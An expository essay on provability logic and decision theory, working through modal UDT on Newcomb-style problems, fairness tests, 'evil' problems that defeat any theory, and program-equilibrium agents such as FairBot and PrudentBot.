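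The simplest such agent either makes a sentence A true or leaves it false, and it wants another sentence, o, to be true. Its rule is

A ↔ □(A → o),

where ↔ means "if and only if" and □p means "p is provable in Peano arithmetic". So the agent acts if and only if it can prove that acting implies o. Slepnev considers four possibilities for o. It may be true whatever the agent does, or false whatever the agent does. It may be A itself, so that the agent gets what it wants by acting, or it may be "not A", so that it gets what it wants by refraining.

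A appears on both sides of the rule, so the rule doesn't obviously settle whether the agent acts. When o is "not A", for instance, the agent acts if and only if it can prove that if it acts, then it doesn't. Provability logic shows that the rule has exactly one solution in each case and gives a way to calculate it.

### The rules of GL

Provability logic, or GL for Gödel and Löb, is propositional logic with the extra symbol □. Its formulas contain variables such as p and q, the connectives "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "not" (¬) and "if" (→), and the symbols ⊤ for a trivial truth and ⊥ for a contradiction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* gives two axioms in addition to the laws of propositional logic:

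□(p → q) → (□p → □q)

□(□p → p) → □p.

GL also has two rules of inference. The first allows inferring q from p and p → q. The second allows inferring □p once GL has proved p. The second rule applies only to theorems, so it doesn't make p → □p valid, and many true sentences are unprovable.

The axiom with one □ inside another expresses Löb's theorem, which the previous section used. Gödel had studied a sentence that asserts its own unprovability. In 1952, the logician Leon Henkin asked whether a sentence that asserts its own provability is provable, and Löb's theorem shows that every such sentence is. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the special case of Löb's theorem in which p is ⊥, because "if ⊥ is provable, then ⊥" means that Peano arithmetic (PA) is consistent.

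*A primer on provability logic* says readers needn't memorize the axioms. GL proves a formula exactly when PA proves every sentence obtained by replacing the formula's variables with sentences of arithmetic. So if PA can verify a result about programs, that result carries over to GL, and a result in GL holds for any programs that fit its formulas.

### Why the agent's rule has one solution

The translation works because of the fixed-point theorem, which Dick de Jongh and Giovanni Sambin proved independently in 1975. Let F(p) be a formula in which every occurrence of p is inside a □. Then there is a formula B, which doesn't contain p, such that GL proves B ↔ F(B). This solution is unique up to provable equivalence in GL.

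Without the condition about □, an equation may have no solution, as with p ↔ ¬p, or many, as with p ↔ p, which every sentence solves. The equation p ↔ ¬□p meets the condition and has the single solution ¬□⊥. This equation describes Gödel's sentence, which is equivalent to the statement of its own unprovability, so Gödel's sentence is also equivalent to "PA is consistent".

The solution is easy to find for closed formulas, which are those without variables. The method uses a row of worlds numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, each of which "sees" all the lower ones. The connectives work as usual within a world, and □p is true at a world if p is true at every world it sees. World 0 sees no worlds, so every formula of the form □p is true there. This includes □⊥, which is false at every other world.

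If a closed formula has at most d boxes nested inside one another, its truth value is the same at every world from d upwards. Its values say two things about the corresponding sentence of arithmetic:

- PA proves the sentence if and only if the formula is true at every world.
- The sentence is true if and only if the formula is true from some world on.

World 0 represents the supposition that PA is inconsistent, world 1 that PA is consistent but proves that it is inconsistent, and higher worlds represent less direct failures. If PA proves only truths, all these suppositions are false, but PA can't refute any of them, so any statement PA proves must hold at every world.

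In the general theory, worlds may branch as long as no path through them is infinite. For closed formulas, only a world's height matters, so a single row of worlds is enough.

The table applies this to Slepnev's agent.

| Outcome o | A at world 0 | A at world 1 | A from world 2 on | Solution for A | Does the agent get o? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ⊤ | true | true | true | ⊤ | yes |
| ⊥ | true | false | false | □⊥ | no |
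| A | true | true | true | ⊤ | yes |
| ¬A | true | false | false | □⊥ | yes |

In the bottom row, A is true at world 0 because every formula that begins with □ is true there. World 1 sees world 0, where A is true and ¬A is false. A → ¬A is therefore false at world 0, which makes A false at world 1. All higher worlds also see world 0, so A is false at those worlds too. The agent doesn't act, and it gets what it wants. It fails to get o only when o is impossible.

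### Agents and decision problems as lists of formulas

Most problems have more than two actions or outcomes, so Fallenstein uses lists of formulas.

- An *agent* is a list A₁, …, Aₘ of closed formulas, where Aᵢ means that the agent takes action i. GL must prove that exactly one of them is true.
- A *universe* is a list U₁, …, Uₙ of closed formulas, one for each outcome from best to worst, with the same requirement.
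- A *decision problem* is a universe with a slot for an agent. Its formulas P₁, …, Pₙ contain variables a₁, …, aₘ for the agent's actions, which may occur inside or outside □.
- A *decision theory* is an agent with a slot for a universe. Its formulas T₁, …, Tₘ contain variables u₁, …, uₙ for the outcomes, and these may occur only inside □.

The last two definitions treat □ differently because a universe program may run the agent, but the agent may only prove things about the universe.

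Suppose a universe program returns 10 if the agent takes action 1 and 5 otherwise, and the agent takes action 1 if and only if PA proves that doing so yields 10. If a stands for "the agent takes action 1" and u for "the universe returns 10", the universe program translates to u ↔ a and the agent to a ↔ □(a → u). Substituting a for u gives a ↔ □(a → a), which is Slepnev's agent with A as the outcome, so the agent takes action 1. This result holds for the original programs because PA can verify both equivalences from the source code, and the solution is unique among sentences of arithmetic as well as among formulas of GL.

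When a decision theory T meets a decision problem P, the agent's formulas must satisfy

A ↔ T(P(A)),

for the whole list at once. Everything that T contains about the universe is inside □, so every mention of the agent on the right-hand side is inside □ too. A version of the fixed-point theorem for several formulas then guarantees exactly one result. The worlds show why. The agent's action at a world depends only on what happens at lower worlds, and the outcome at that world depends on the action there and on lower worlds. The calculation therefore gives the action at world 0, the outcome at world 0, the action at world 1, and so on, and no step leaves a choice open.

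Not every formal model in which agents respond to each other gives a unique result. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano et al., 2014) discusses an earlier proposal in which each player's strategy depends directly on the other's output. Often several pairs of outputs are consistent with the strategies, or none is. The paper instead studies "modal agents", whose moves depend only on what is provable about the opponent's moves. FairBot, for example, cooperates if and only if it can prove that its opponent cooperates. The opponent takes the place of the universe, and the result is again unique.

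### Modal UDT

Modal UDT is the decision theory that corresponds to Slepnev's agent with a halting oracle. It searches as follows.

1. Take the best outcome. For each action in a fixed order, check whether PA proves that taking the action implies the outcome. Return the first action that passes.
2. If none passes, repeat step 1 with the next-best outcome, and so on down to the worst.
3. If no action provably implies any outcome, return a default action.

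To turn this into formulas, write one for each action, stating when the search returns it. For an action i other than the default, the formula is

Aᵢ ↔ ⋁ⱼ [□(Aᵢ → Uⱼ) ∧ ⋀ ¬□(Aₖ → Uₗ)],

where the ⋁ runs over all outcomes j, and the ⋀ runs over all pairs of an outcome l and an action k that the search checks before j and i. The formula for the default action has one more alternative, that no pair at all is provable.

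The search has no separate chicken rule, because starting from the best outcome has a similar effect, as it does for Benson-Tilsen's agent.

### Newcomb's problem with two kinds of predictor

Let action 1 be taking only box B and action 2 be taking both boxes. One-boxing comes first in the search and is also the default. If f means that box B is full, the problem consists of four formulas.

| Outcome | Formula |
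|---|---|
| $1,001,000 | a₂ ∧ f |
| $1,000,000 | a₁ ∧ f |
| $1,000 | a₂ ∧ ¬f |
| $0 | a₁ ∧ ¬f |

The meaning of f depends on how the predictor works. If the predictor runs the agent and fills the box when the agent takes one box, then f is a₁. If the predictor fills the box when PA proves that the agent takes one box, then f is □a₁. In the story, both predictors "foresee" the agent's choice.

With f = a₁, the worlds give these results.

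| World | Statement that ends the search | Action | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | one-boxing implies $1,001,000 | one box | $1,000,000 |
| 1 | two-boxing implies $1,001,000 | both boxes | $1,000 |
| 2 and above | one-boxing implies $1,000,000 | one box | $1,000,000 |

At world 0 every statement counts as provable, so the agent acts on the first one it checks, that one-boxing implies $1,001,000. This statement is not provable at world 1, because the agent took one box at world 0 and got only $1,000,000. But the agent didn't take both boxes at world 0, so nothing contradicts the claim that two-boxing implies $1,001,000, and the agent takes both. At world 2, both claims have counterexamples at lower worlds, so the search moves on to $1,000,000. The agent then takes one box, because "one-boxing implies $1,000,000" follows from the definition of the problem and is true at every world. The same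 counterexamples apply at all higher worlds, so the action never changes again. The agent really takes one box and gets $1,000,000. It would do the same with a different default or if it checked two-boxing first.

With f = □a₁, box B is full at a world if the agent takes one box at every lower world.

| World | Statement that ends the search | Action | Box B | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | one-boxing implies $1,001,000 | one box | full | $1,000,000 |
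| 1 | two-boxing implies $1,001,000 | both boxes | full | $1,001,000 |
| 2 | two-boxing implies $1,001,000 | both boxes | empty | $1,000 |
| 3 | one-boxing implies $1,000,000 | one box | empty | $0 |
| 4 and above | none | one box, by default | empty | $0 |

World 1 sees only world 0, where the agent takes one box, so at world 1 the box is full and taking both pays $1,001,000. This confirms the claim that led the agent to take both, so it takes both again at world 2, where the box is empty. By world 4, each action has led to two different payoffs at lower worlds, so no action provably implies any outcome and the agent takes its default action.

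So the agent takes one box and gets nothing. The predictor leaves the box empty because it cannot prove a₁, which is false at worlds 1 and 2. For an agent that always takes one box without reasoning, a₁ is ⊤. PA proves ⊤, so that agent gets $1,000,000.

Fallenstein and Soares found that modal UDT takes its default action against this predictor. The table shows the same result. Switching the default to two-boxing changes only the bottom row, and the agent then takes both boxes and gets $1,000. The result also depends on the search order. If the agent checks two-boxing before one-boxing, it takes both boxes at worlds 0 and 1 and one box from world 2 on. PA then proves that one-boxing implies $0 but proves nothing about the payoff of two-boxing. The search ends with that statement, so the agent takes one box and gets nothing, whatever its default.

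The decision theory that leaves the million unclaimed here gets $1,000,000 when the predictor runs the agent instead of relying on proof, so the loss doesn't show that the theory is at fault. The proof-based predictor also isn't accurate in the sense the story requires, because an empty box can mean either that it predicts two-boxing or that it has failed to prove anything. The encoding f = □a₁ treats these two cases alike.

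### Giving the predictor stronger axioms

The predictor seems to need stronger axioms. Barasz and colleagues use a series of systems in which PA+1 is PA with the added axiom "PA is consistent", PA+2 adds "PA+1 is consistent", and so on. A closed formula is provable in PA+n if it is true at every world from n upwards, so each new axiom removes one more world from consideration. In the table above, a₁ is true from world 3 on, so PA+3 proves that the agent takes one box.

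But if the predictor uses PA+3, both the decision problem and the agent's behavior change. Box B is now full at a world if the agent takes one box at every lower world from 3 upwards. The box is full at worlds 0 to 3, and the agent takes both boxes at worlds 1 to 4 and one box only from world 5 on. PA+3 can't prove that the agent takes one box, and the agent still gets nothing.

*PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT* gives a similar result for an improved agent. "Escalating" modal UDT uses PA for its first check, PA+1 for its second, and so on, so later checks can rely on the failure of earlier ones. If this agent checks one-boxing first against a predictor using plain PA, it takes both boxes and gets $1,000. It can prove that two-boxing yields $1,000, and the opaque box is empty in any case.

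A predictor using PA+100 doesn't always predict this agent correctly, even if the agent makes fewer than 100 checks. In one counterexample, action 2 yields 5, while action 1 yields 10 if the predictor proves that the agent takes action 2, and 0 otherwise. The agent takes action 2, but PA+100 can't prove it, because the agent still takes action 1 at worlds 100 and 101.

If the payoffs 10 and 0 are swapped, the predictor correctly proves that the agent takes action 2. The agent gets 5, but an agent that always takes action 1 gets 10. Escalating modal UDT rejects action 1 because its first check uses only PA. To prove that action 1 yields 10, PA would have to prove that PA+100 is consistent.

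A predictor can avoid these failures if it knows every true Π₁ statement, meaning one of the form "all numbers have a certain checkable property". These truths include the consistency of PA, PA+1 and every later system in the series, so the predictor can rule out all the numbered worlds and determine what any agent defined in GL does. The agent must also be able to prove that the predictor can do this. *Agent simulates predictor using second level oracles* gives the agent an oracle for ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which are strong enough to prove it. The agent then proves that one-boxing yields $1,000,000, and takes one box.

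The same post and *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* also describe cases in which the agent can work out what the predictor does. The agent then takes both boxes and finds box B empty. So Newcomb's problem with proof-based agents and predictors isn't fully specified until the analyst states which axioms and oracles each side has.

### A problem where valid proofs mislead the agent

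Modal UDT can also do badly when it can prove exactly one outcome for each action. Fallenstein's example has two actions and three outcomes. Action 2 always brings the middle outcome. Action 1 brings the worst outcome if PA proves that the agent doesn't take action 1, and the best outcome otherwise.

| Outcome | Formula |
|---|---|
| best | a₁ ∧ ¬□¬a₁ |
| middle | a₂ |
| worst | a₁ ∧ □¬a₁ |

PA proves only truths, so it never proves that an agent refrains from an action it takes. Any agent that takes action 1 therefore gets the best outcome, but Modal UDT takes action 2.

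| World | Statement that ends the search | Action | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | action 1 implies the best outcome | 1 | worst |
| 1 | action 2 implies the best outcome | 2 | middle |
| 2 and above | action 2 implies the middle outcome | 2 | middle |

The agent takes action 1 only at world 0, where □¬a₁ is true because every formula that begins with □ is true there. So PA proves that taking action 1 implies the worst outcome. The proof is valid, but it concerns what would follow if PA were inconsistent, the only case in which the agent takes action 1.

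Fallenstein traces this to the built-in version of the chicken rule. The rule ensures that the agent takes each action at some world, so that "if I take action 1" is not vacuous. But if the agent doesn't really take an action, it can take that action only at worlds where PA "proves" that it doesn't. Such worlds are unreliable for evaluating a problem whose payoffs depend on that proof. The program from the previous section whose payoff depends on PA's consistency fails for much the same reason.

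An observer can't detect the problem from the agent's proofs. Suppose instead that a universe rewards action 1 if PA is consistent and action 2 if it isn't. If modal UDT checks action 1 first, it can prove that action 2 goes unrewarded, but it can't prove the outcome of action 1. It therefore chooses action 2 and misses the reward, but an observer can tell from the missing proof about action 1 that the choice may be bad. No proof is missing in Fallenstein's problem, so by this test modal UDT should choose well.

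Stronger axioms help with this particular problem. If the agent searches for proofs in PA+1, it ignores world 0, takes action 1 at every world and gets the best outcome. But if □ in the problem also means provability in PA+1, the agent takes action 2 again. Fallenstein notes that one can build such a problem for each stronger system.

### Calculating the results by computer

A computer can do these calculations because an algorithm can decide whether GL proves any given formula. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that this problem is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the length of the input. This hardness result applies to formulas with variables, but an agent paired with a decision problem gives closed formulas, which a program can evaluate by working up from world 0 until the truth values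 stop changing.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* reports results that two of its authors checked with a program they wrote to work out how modal agents play against each other. Arbital's *Modal combat* describes such contests and notes how quickly one can find the result. Fallenstein and Soares later added modal UDT to the program in a few lines of code that closely follow the search described above. They wrote this code quickly and did not guarantee that it was correct.

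They then tried the program on Newcomb's problem with a predictor that looks for proofs in PA. They had already worked out the answer on a whiteboard and believed they had proved it, but the program gave a different one. When they rechecked their proof, they found a mistake. The corrected proof showed, as the program had, that the agent takes its default action.

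## Checking whether a problem is fair, and what no theory can achieve

Modal UDT takes one box against the predictor that looks for proofs and gets nothing, while an agent that always takes one box gets $1,000,000. Since both agents act the same way, the difference might come from a flaw in modal UDT or in the problem. We need a test of whether a problem pays agents for what they do or for how they are built to decide which.

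Whether a problem is fair matters because many arguments in decision theory compare how much agents win. Yudkowsky and Soares explain that dominance can't replace this comparison because each theory defines dominance differently. In Newcomb's problem, two-boxing dominates if one varies the act and holds the prediction fixed, but switching from one box to two makes the agent poorer if one holds fixed the link between the agent's procedure and the prediction. They therefore prefer to judge theories by how much utility each tends to achieve in practice.

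An agent's winnings tell us nothing about how good its decision theory is if the problem rewards agents for which theory they use. *Problematic Problems for TDT*, which the LessWrong user drnickbone posted in 2012, describes a predictor that leaves box B empty if it detects that the agent runs timeless decision theory (TDT), a forerunner of FDT, and otherwise puts the million in. A commenter on the post made the same point with "alphabetic decision theory", which takes whichever option comes first in the alphabet. This is a terrible theory, but its followers would do best in a universe that paid them $1,000 and tortured everyone else.

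### The formal test

A problem is fair, or extensional, if any two agents that take the same action get the same outcome. Fallenstein put this into provability logic. Let a and b be the lists of formulas for two agents' actions, and P(a) the list of outcomes when the first agent fills the slot in problem P. The problem is provably fair if GL proves

(a ↔ b) → (P(a) ↔ P(b)),

where ↔ between two lists means that each formula in one is equivalent to the matching formula in the other.

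If the agent's action appears only outside □, the problem automatically passes the fairness check. The outcome formulas then combine the agent's formulas using only "and", "or" and "not", so replacing a formula with another of the same truth value doesn't change the outcome. Newcomb's problem passes when the predictor runs the agent, because "box B is full" is then a₁.

Inside □ the replacement can fail, since two sentences may both be true when only one of them is provable. Take an agent that always takes one box, so that a₁ is ⊤, and an agent that takes one box if and only if PA is consistent, so that its formula is ¬□⊥. PA is consistent, so both take one box. For the proof-based predictor to treat them alike, GL would have to prove

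(⊤ ↔ ¬□⊥) → (□⊤ ↔ □¬□⊥).

This simplifies to ¬□⊥ → □¬□⊥, which means "if PA is consistent, then PA proves its own consistency". That is false by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, and GL proves only truths, so GL does not prove it. The predictor fills the box for the first agent and leaves it empty for the second. So the problem in which modal UDT fails to get the million is unfair, and that failure is weak evidence against modal UDT.

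Some problems are fair, but not provably so. In the example where valid proofs mislead modal UDT, the payoff of action 1 depends on what PA proves, but in reality every agent that takes action 1 gets the best outcome. GL can't prove this because it can't rule out world 1, where an agent may take action 1 even though PA "proves" that it doesn't.

Whether a problem is fair also depends on what counts as the action. In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, an agent that always takes one box finds box B full and gets the million. An agent that takes one box only when it sees that box B is empty finds it empty, takes it alone and gets nothing. Both agents take one box but get different payoffs, so the problem fails the test if "action" means the final move and passes if it means the whole policy.

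### A fair problem that each theory loses

Fairness doesn't protect a theory from problems designed against it. In drnickbone's first fair problem, the predictor announces that it has already simulated a TDT agent facing this same problem, and that it filled box B if and only if the simulated agent took one box. In Slepnev's universe program, only the predictor's line changes:

```
box2 = 1000000 if TDT() == 1 else 0
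```

A TDT agent can prove that its choice matches the simulated one, so it takes one box and gets $1,000,000. A CDT agent can follow the same reasoning, conclude that the box is full, and take both for $1,001,000. The payoff depends only on which boxes the agent takes. Since box A could hold any amount up to $1,000,000, the CDT agent could get up to twice as much as the TDT agent.

*A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses* (Skalse, 2021) gives a way to construct a counterexample to any decision theory, here called XDT. An agent may take a transparent box containing $1,000 or an opaque box, but not both. The opaque box is empty if XDT permits taking it, and otherwise contains $2,000. The agent knows this rule.

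| What XDT permits | Opaque box | An XDT agent gets | The best choice gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the transparent box | $2,000 | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| Only the opaque box | empty | $0 | $1,000 |
| Either | empty | $1,000 or $0 | $1,000 |

This case requires calculating what XDT recommends, which must be possible if anyone is to follow XDT, but it doesn't require predicting the agent. It also avoids the common complaint that the predictor in Newcomb's problem offers one-boxers better options than two-boxers, because here the opaque box has the same contents whoever is choosing.

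Fallenstein built the general case in GL and called the results "evil" problems. For any modal decision theory T, the corresponding evil problem gives the best outcome to agents that differ from T and the second-best to agents that match it.

1. Write F(a, b) for the rule "best outcome if a and b differ, second-best if they are the same".
2. Find the action list B that satisfies B ↔ T(F(B, B)). T mentions its universe only inside □, so the fixed-point theorem guarantees exactly one solution.
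3. Define the problem as P(a) = F(a, B). B is now a fixed list of closed formulas, and the agent's action a appears only outside □, so P is provably fair.
4. Put T into the problem. Step 2 says that B ↔ T(P(B)), which is the condition for B to be what T does in P. T therefore matches B and gets the second-best outcome.

B amounts to one particular action, so a simple agent that always takes some other action, without reasoning, does better and gets the best outcome.

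Here are the results when modal UDT has two actions, checks action 1 first, and faces the problem built against it.

| World | Statement that ends the search | Modal UDT's action | Outcome for "always take action 2" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | action 1 implies the best outcome | 1 | best |
| 1 | action 2 implies the best outcome | 2 | second-best |
| 2 and above | action 1 implies the second-best outcome | 1 | best |

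Modal UDT gets the second-best outcome at every world. In reality it takes action 1, although action 2 would have been better. PA can't prove this, because world 1 is a counterexample.

### Agents that randomize

An agent might toss a coin to avoid being put at a disadvantage. Suppose the problem compares an agent's action with a single simulated run of T, and T picks between two actions by tossing a fair coin whose result the simulation can't copy. Then every agent matches the simulation half the time, so none has an advantage.

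To defeat this, drnickbone's second problem depends on the probability that TDT takes each box, rather than on a single choice. The agent may take one of ten boxes. The predictor simulates TDT many times and puts $1,000,000 in the box TDT is least likely to take, or the lowest-numbered one if several tie. A TDT agent can't give its least likely box a probability above 10%, so it does best by choosing among all ten with equal probability. The boxes then tie, so the money is in box 1, and the agent wins it a tenth of the time. Any other agent can work this out and take box 1. With a thousand boxes, the TDT agent's chance falls to one in a thousand, while the other agent still always wins.

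### What modal UDT can achieve

No modal decision theory does as well as every rival on every fair problem. Fallenstein proved that modal UDT meets a weaker standard. For every provably fair problem, there is a true statement φ such that modal UDT does as well as any agent can if it searches for proofs in PA with φ as an extra axiom. Fallenstein, Kenny Easwaran and Nate Soares had earlier proved a version for agents that search only up to a maximum proof length.

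The proof starts from the agents that always take the same action. Let f(i) be the outcome in the problem for the agent that always takes action i, and let φ list the facts about which outcome each of these agents gets. These facts are all true and can be expressed in GL.

1. Because the problem is fair, every agent that takes action i gets f(i). The best outcome any agent can get is therefore the best of the f(i). Call it j\*, and let i\* be the first action in the search order that brings it.
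2. With φ as an axiom, PA proves "if I take i\*, I get j\*". If the agent takes i\*, its action list matches that of "always take i\*". By provable fairness it gets the same outcome, and φ states that this outcome is j\*.
3. The search doesn't stop before it reaches this statement. Suppose it stopped earlier, on "if I take i′, I get j′". The agent would then take i′, and since the axioms are true it would really get j′. If j′ were better than j\*, the agent would get more than any agent can. If j′ were j\* itself, i′ would be an earlier action that brings j\*, and i\* would not be the first.

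So the agent takes i\* and gets j\*. Step 2 takes place inside the agent's proof system, so the problem has to be *provably* fair.

The theorem can seem weak because φ gives the agent the payoff table, and for every fair problem there is also an agent that takes the right action without any reasoning. A later improvement by Fallenstein and a colleague addresses this by replacing φ with a consistency axiom. The formulas for what "always take action i" gets are closed, so if they have at most n nested boxes, PA+n proves all the true ones. Setting up the agent requires knowing only how deeply the problem's boxes are nested, not which action is best. The same agent then does as well as possible on every provably fair problem up to that depth.

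In the worked example, PA+2 is enough. It excludes worlds 0 and 1, so it proves that plain modal UDT takes action 1 and that action 2 brings the best outcome. A version of modal UDT that searches in PA+2 takes action 2 and gets that outcome. But this stronger version is also a modal decision theory, so it has its own evil problem, whose definition must nest boxes more than two deep. No single axiom of this kind is strong enough for every fair problem, although each fair problem has one that is.

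### Whether the rival just thinks longer

These results suggest that the loser may lose only because it has less time to think. A rival that wins by reasoning has to work out what T does before choosing, so it must think for longer than T. It's no surprise that an agent with eleven years to think can beat one with ten. On this view, an evil problem is a calculation slightly too hard for the loser, and telling it the answer would remove the disadvantage.

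For modal UDT, the move from PA to PA+2 fits this description, but not every case does. Suppose the predictor simulates a UDT agent that has been told that CDT agents take both boxes, and fills box B if the simulated agent takes only that box. A real UDT agent with the same information still takes only box B, because its choice and the simulated choice come from the same procedure. The CDT agent knows nothing that the UDT agent doesn't, and gets $1,000 more only because the predictor simulated a UDT agent instead of a CDT agent.

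A variant in the comments on *Problematic Problems for TDT* removes even that advantage. The predictor tosses a coin to decide whether to simulate a CDT agent or a TDT agent, and fills box B if the simulated agent takes one box. The TDT agent takes one box and expects $500,000. The CDT agent takes both and expects $501,000 (the comment gives $500,500, which leaves out half of the $1,000). The TDT agent can't do better by also taking both, because box B would then always be empty and both agents would get $1,000. Its highest possible expected payoff is therefore lower than what another agent can get.

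An agent could also try to escape by differing slightly from the simulated program. If two TDT programs differ only in a source-code comment, and the predictor reveals which one it simulated, the other can take both boxes. The post's discussion raises two difficulties. The escaping program has its own evil problem, in which the predictor simulates that exact program. Programs that treat such trivial differences as breaking the link between them may also stop cooperating with near copies of themselves.

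### What winnings can show

A defender of XDT may say that evil problems should not count as fair. Skalse replies that excluding them requires a principle, and that the obvious ones don't apply because these problems are winnable and never check which theory the agent follows. A ban on problems that mention XDT would be hard to enforce, since a universe program can calculate what XDT recommends with code that looks nothing like XDT.

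Another defence is that XDT agents and their rivals face different problems. The boxes are the same and the agents see the same things, but an agent that knows its own theory can predict its own choice, so the agents assign different probabilities to what they will find if they take the opaque box. Skalse thinks this defence could work. But EDT and CDT agents who know their own theories also have different beliefs about the opaque box in Newcomb's problem, so anyone who uses this defence can no longer cite the one-boxer's million as evidence that EDT is better than CDT.

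Or XDT may be making the right choice even though it gets less. Its followers get $1,000 if it recommends the transparent box and would get nothing if it recommended the opaque box. The rival that takes the opaque box and gets $2,000 does not seem to be making a mistake either, so the rational choice would have to depend on which theory an agent already follows. Skalse suspects this amounts to saying that the two face different problems.

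I find the second defence the most natural for the coin-toss case, but the formal results don't depend on it.

 

Every theory earns less than some simple rival on at least one fair problem, so a single fair problem on which one theory earns more than another can't rank them. Comparing theories by their payoffs requires either a class of problems chosen without reference to those theories or a claim about which problems agents are likely to meet. Yudkowsky and Soares make a claim about likely problems when they appeal to what theories "tend to achieve", and neither of Fallenstein's results is about how often any problem occurs.

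The motives of whoever sets the problem give some evidence about that. Soares and Fallenstein describe a researcher who can plant a virus that will cost both him and a trading agent at least $150 million unless the agent wires him $100 million within a day. He plants it only if he is quite sure that the agent will pay. A CDT agent would pay once the virus was in place, because paying costs less than the virus would, so the researcher plants it. An agent that would refuse never faces the threat. Profit therefore gives people a reason to set this problem for agents that pay. Somebody who sets an evil problem makes no such profit and just pays more to agents that differ from its victim.

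## Problems with two agents who read each other's source code

The researcher who plants a virus studies the trading agent before he acts, because his payoff depends on what it does. If the agent can study him too, the problem has two slots for agents, and neither can treat the other as a fixed part of the universe.

The standard example is a prisoner's dilemma that two programs play once. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) uses these payoffs, with the row player's listed first.

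| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Defect | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each player submits a program, which receives the other program's source code and returns a move. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) defines this game for a set of programs that always halt when given each other's code. Any two programs p and q from this set return the moves run(p, q) and run(q, p), which determine the payoffs. The result is an ordinary game in which each player chooses a program.

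A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of this larger game, meaning that neither player could get a higher payoff by changing only their own program. Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the concept in 2004.

### Cooperating only with exact copies

The simplest cooperative equilibrium uses a program now known as CliqueBot:

```
def CliqueBot(opponent):
    return C if opponent == CliqueBot else D
```

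If both players submit CliqueBot, each gets 2. If one player switches to any other program, the other player's CliqueBot defects, and the player who switched gets at most 1. The pair is therefore a program equilibrium, even though defecting dominates in the original game.

Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium. Tennenholtz proved more generally that if players can produce a set of payoffs by choosing their strategies independently, and each player gets at least the lowest payoff the others could hold her to, then some program equilibrium yields those payoffs. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) restates this result. Program equilibrium therefore shows which outcomes are possible, but it rarely predicts a single one.

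CliqueBot is fragile because it cooperates only with programs whose source code is identical to its own. If one player adds a comment to the code, both programs defect. J. V. Howard and R. Preston McAfee each described such a program in the 1980s. *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* (LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2014) reports that Howard wrote his in BASIC and McAfee defined his in the language of recursion theory, so the two programs would not recognize each other. A list of acceptable opponents would help, but each programmer would have to know in advance what the others might write.

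### FairBot

Barasz and colleagues replace the comparison of text with a search for proofs. Their agent FairBot cooperates if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it, and defects otherwise. If PA proves only true statements, FairBot is unexploitable, meaning it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

Two FairBots cooperate with each other. This is less obvious, since each cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other does, but Löb's theorem shows that both searches succeed. Suppose two people have written FairBot independently. Let A be the statement that the first version cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first.

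1. From the code, PA proves □A → B and □B → A.
2. Together these give (□A ∧ □B) → (A ∧ B).
3. Anyone who can prove A ∧ B can prove each part, so □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B).
4. Steps 2 and 3 give □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B).
5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves A ∧ B.

Slepnev found this result first. The proof depends only on what the programs do, so they can be written in different languages. They can even search for proofs in formal systems that contradict each other. A FairBot whose system includes the axiom that PA is inconsistent still cooperates with one whose system includes the axiom that PA is consistent.

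Two FairBots are also in equilibrium. Nobody can get 3 against an unexploitable program, so no replacement does better than 2.

### PrudentBot and a table of matches

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, which cooperates with everyone, so it gets 2 when it could have got 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues regard this as a fault, because many things in the world "cooperate" whatever anyone does. Their example is a cold virus that could mutate and put its host in hospital but almost certainly won't. People wouldn't cooperate with the virus in return by infecting their friends.

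Their PrudentBot cooperates only if the opponent passes two tests:

- PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot.
- The stronger system PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot.

DefectBot always defects. The table shows what the program in each row gets against the program in each column.

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
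| DefectBot | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| FairBot | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| PrudentBot | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

PrudentBot does at least as well as each of the other three against every opponent in the table.

The match between PrudentBot and FairBot shows why the second test needs the stronger system. Let p say that PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot, f that FairBot cooperates with PrudentBot, and d that FairBot cooperates with DefectBot. The definitions become

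f ↔ □p

d ↔ □⊥

p ↔ □f ∧ □(¬□⊥ → ¬d).

FairBot cooperates with DefectBot only if PA proves something false, which gives the formula for d. The second half of the formula for p expresses provability in PA+1.

| World | d | p | f |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | true | true |
| 1 | false | true | true |
| 2 and above | false | true | true |

FairBot cooperates with DefectBot at world 0, where PA "proves" everything, but PrudentBot's second test excludes that world. Both p and f are therefore true at every world, and PA proves that PrudentBot and FairBot cooperate with each other.

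If the second test used PA instead, it would fail at world 1 because of what FairBot does at world 0. PrudentBot would then defect from world 1 on and FairBot from world 2 on, so each agent's actual payoff would be 1. The weaker test fails because PA cannot prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot without proving its own consistency.

PrudentBot has to check what its opponent does against a third program. Barasz and colleagues prove that an agent of this kind can't otherwise cooperate with FairBot and defect against CooperateBot. If the agent considers only what its opponent does against the agent itself, and PA proves that the agent cooperates with FairBot, then PA also proves that FairBot cooperates in return. The agent then can't distinguish FairBot from CooperateBot, so it treats them alike.

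### Why there is no best program

These results show that programs can cooperate without identical code or any prior agreement about how to write it. But they do not identify the best program to submit, because for any program X, someone can write an opponent that cooperates with every program except X.

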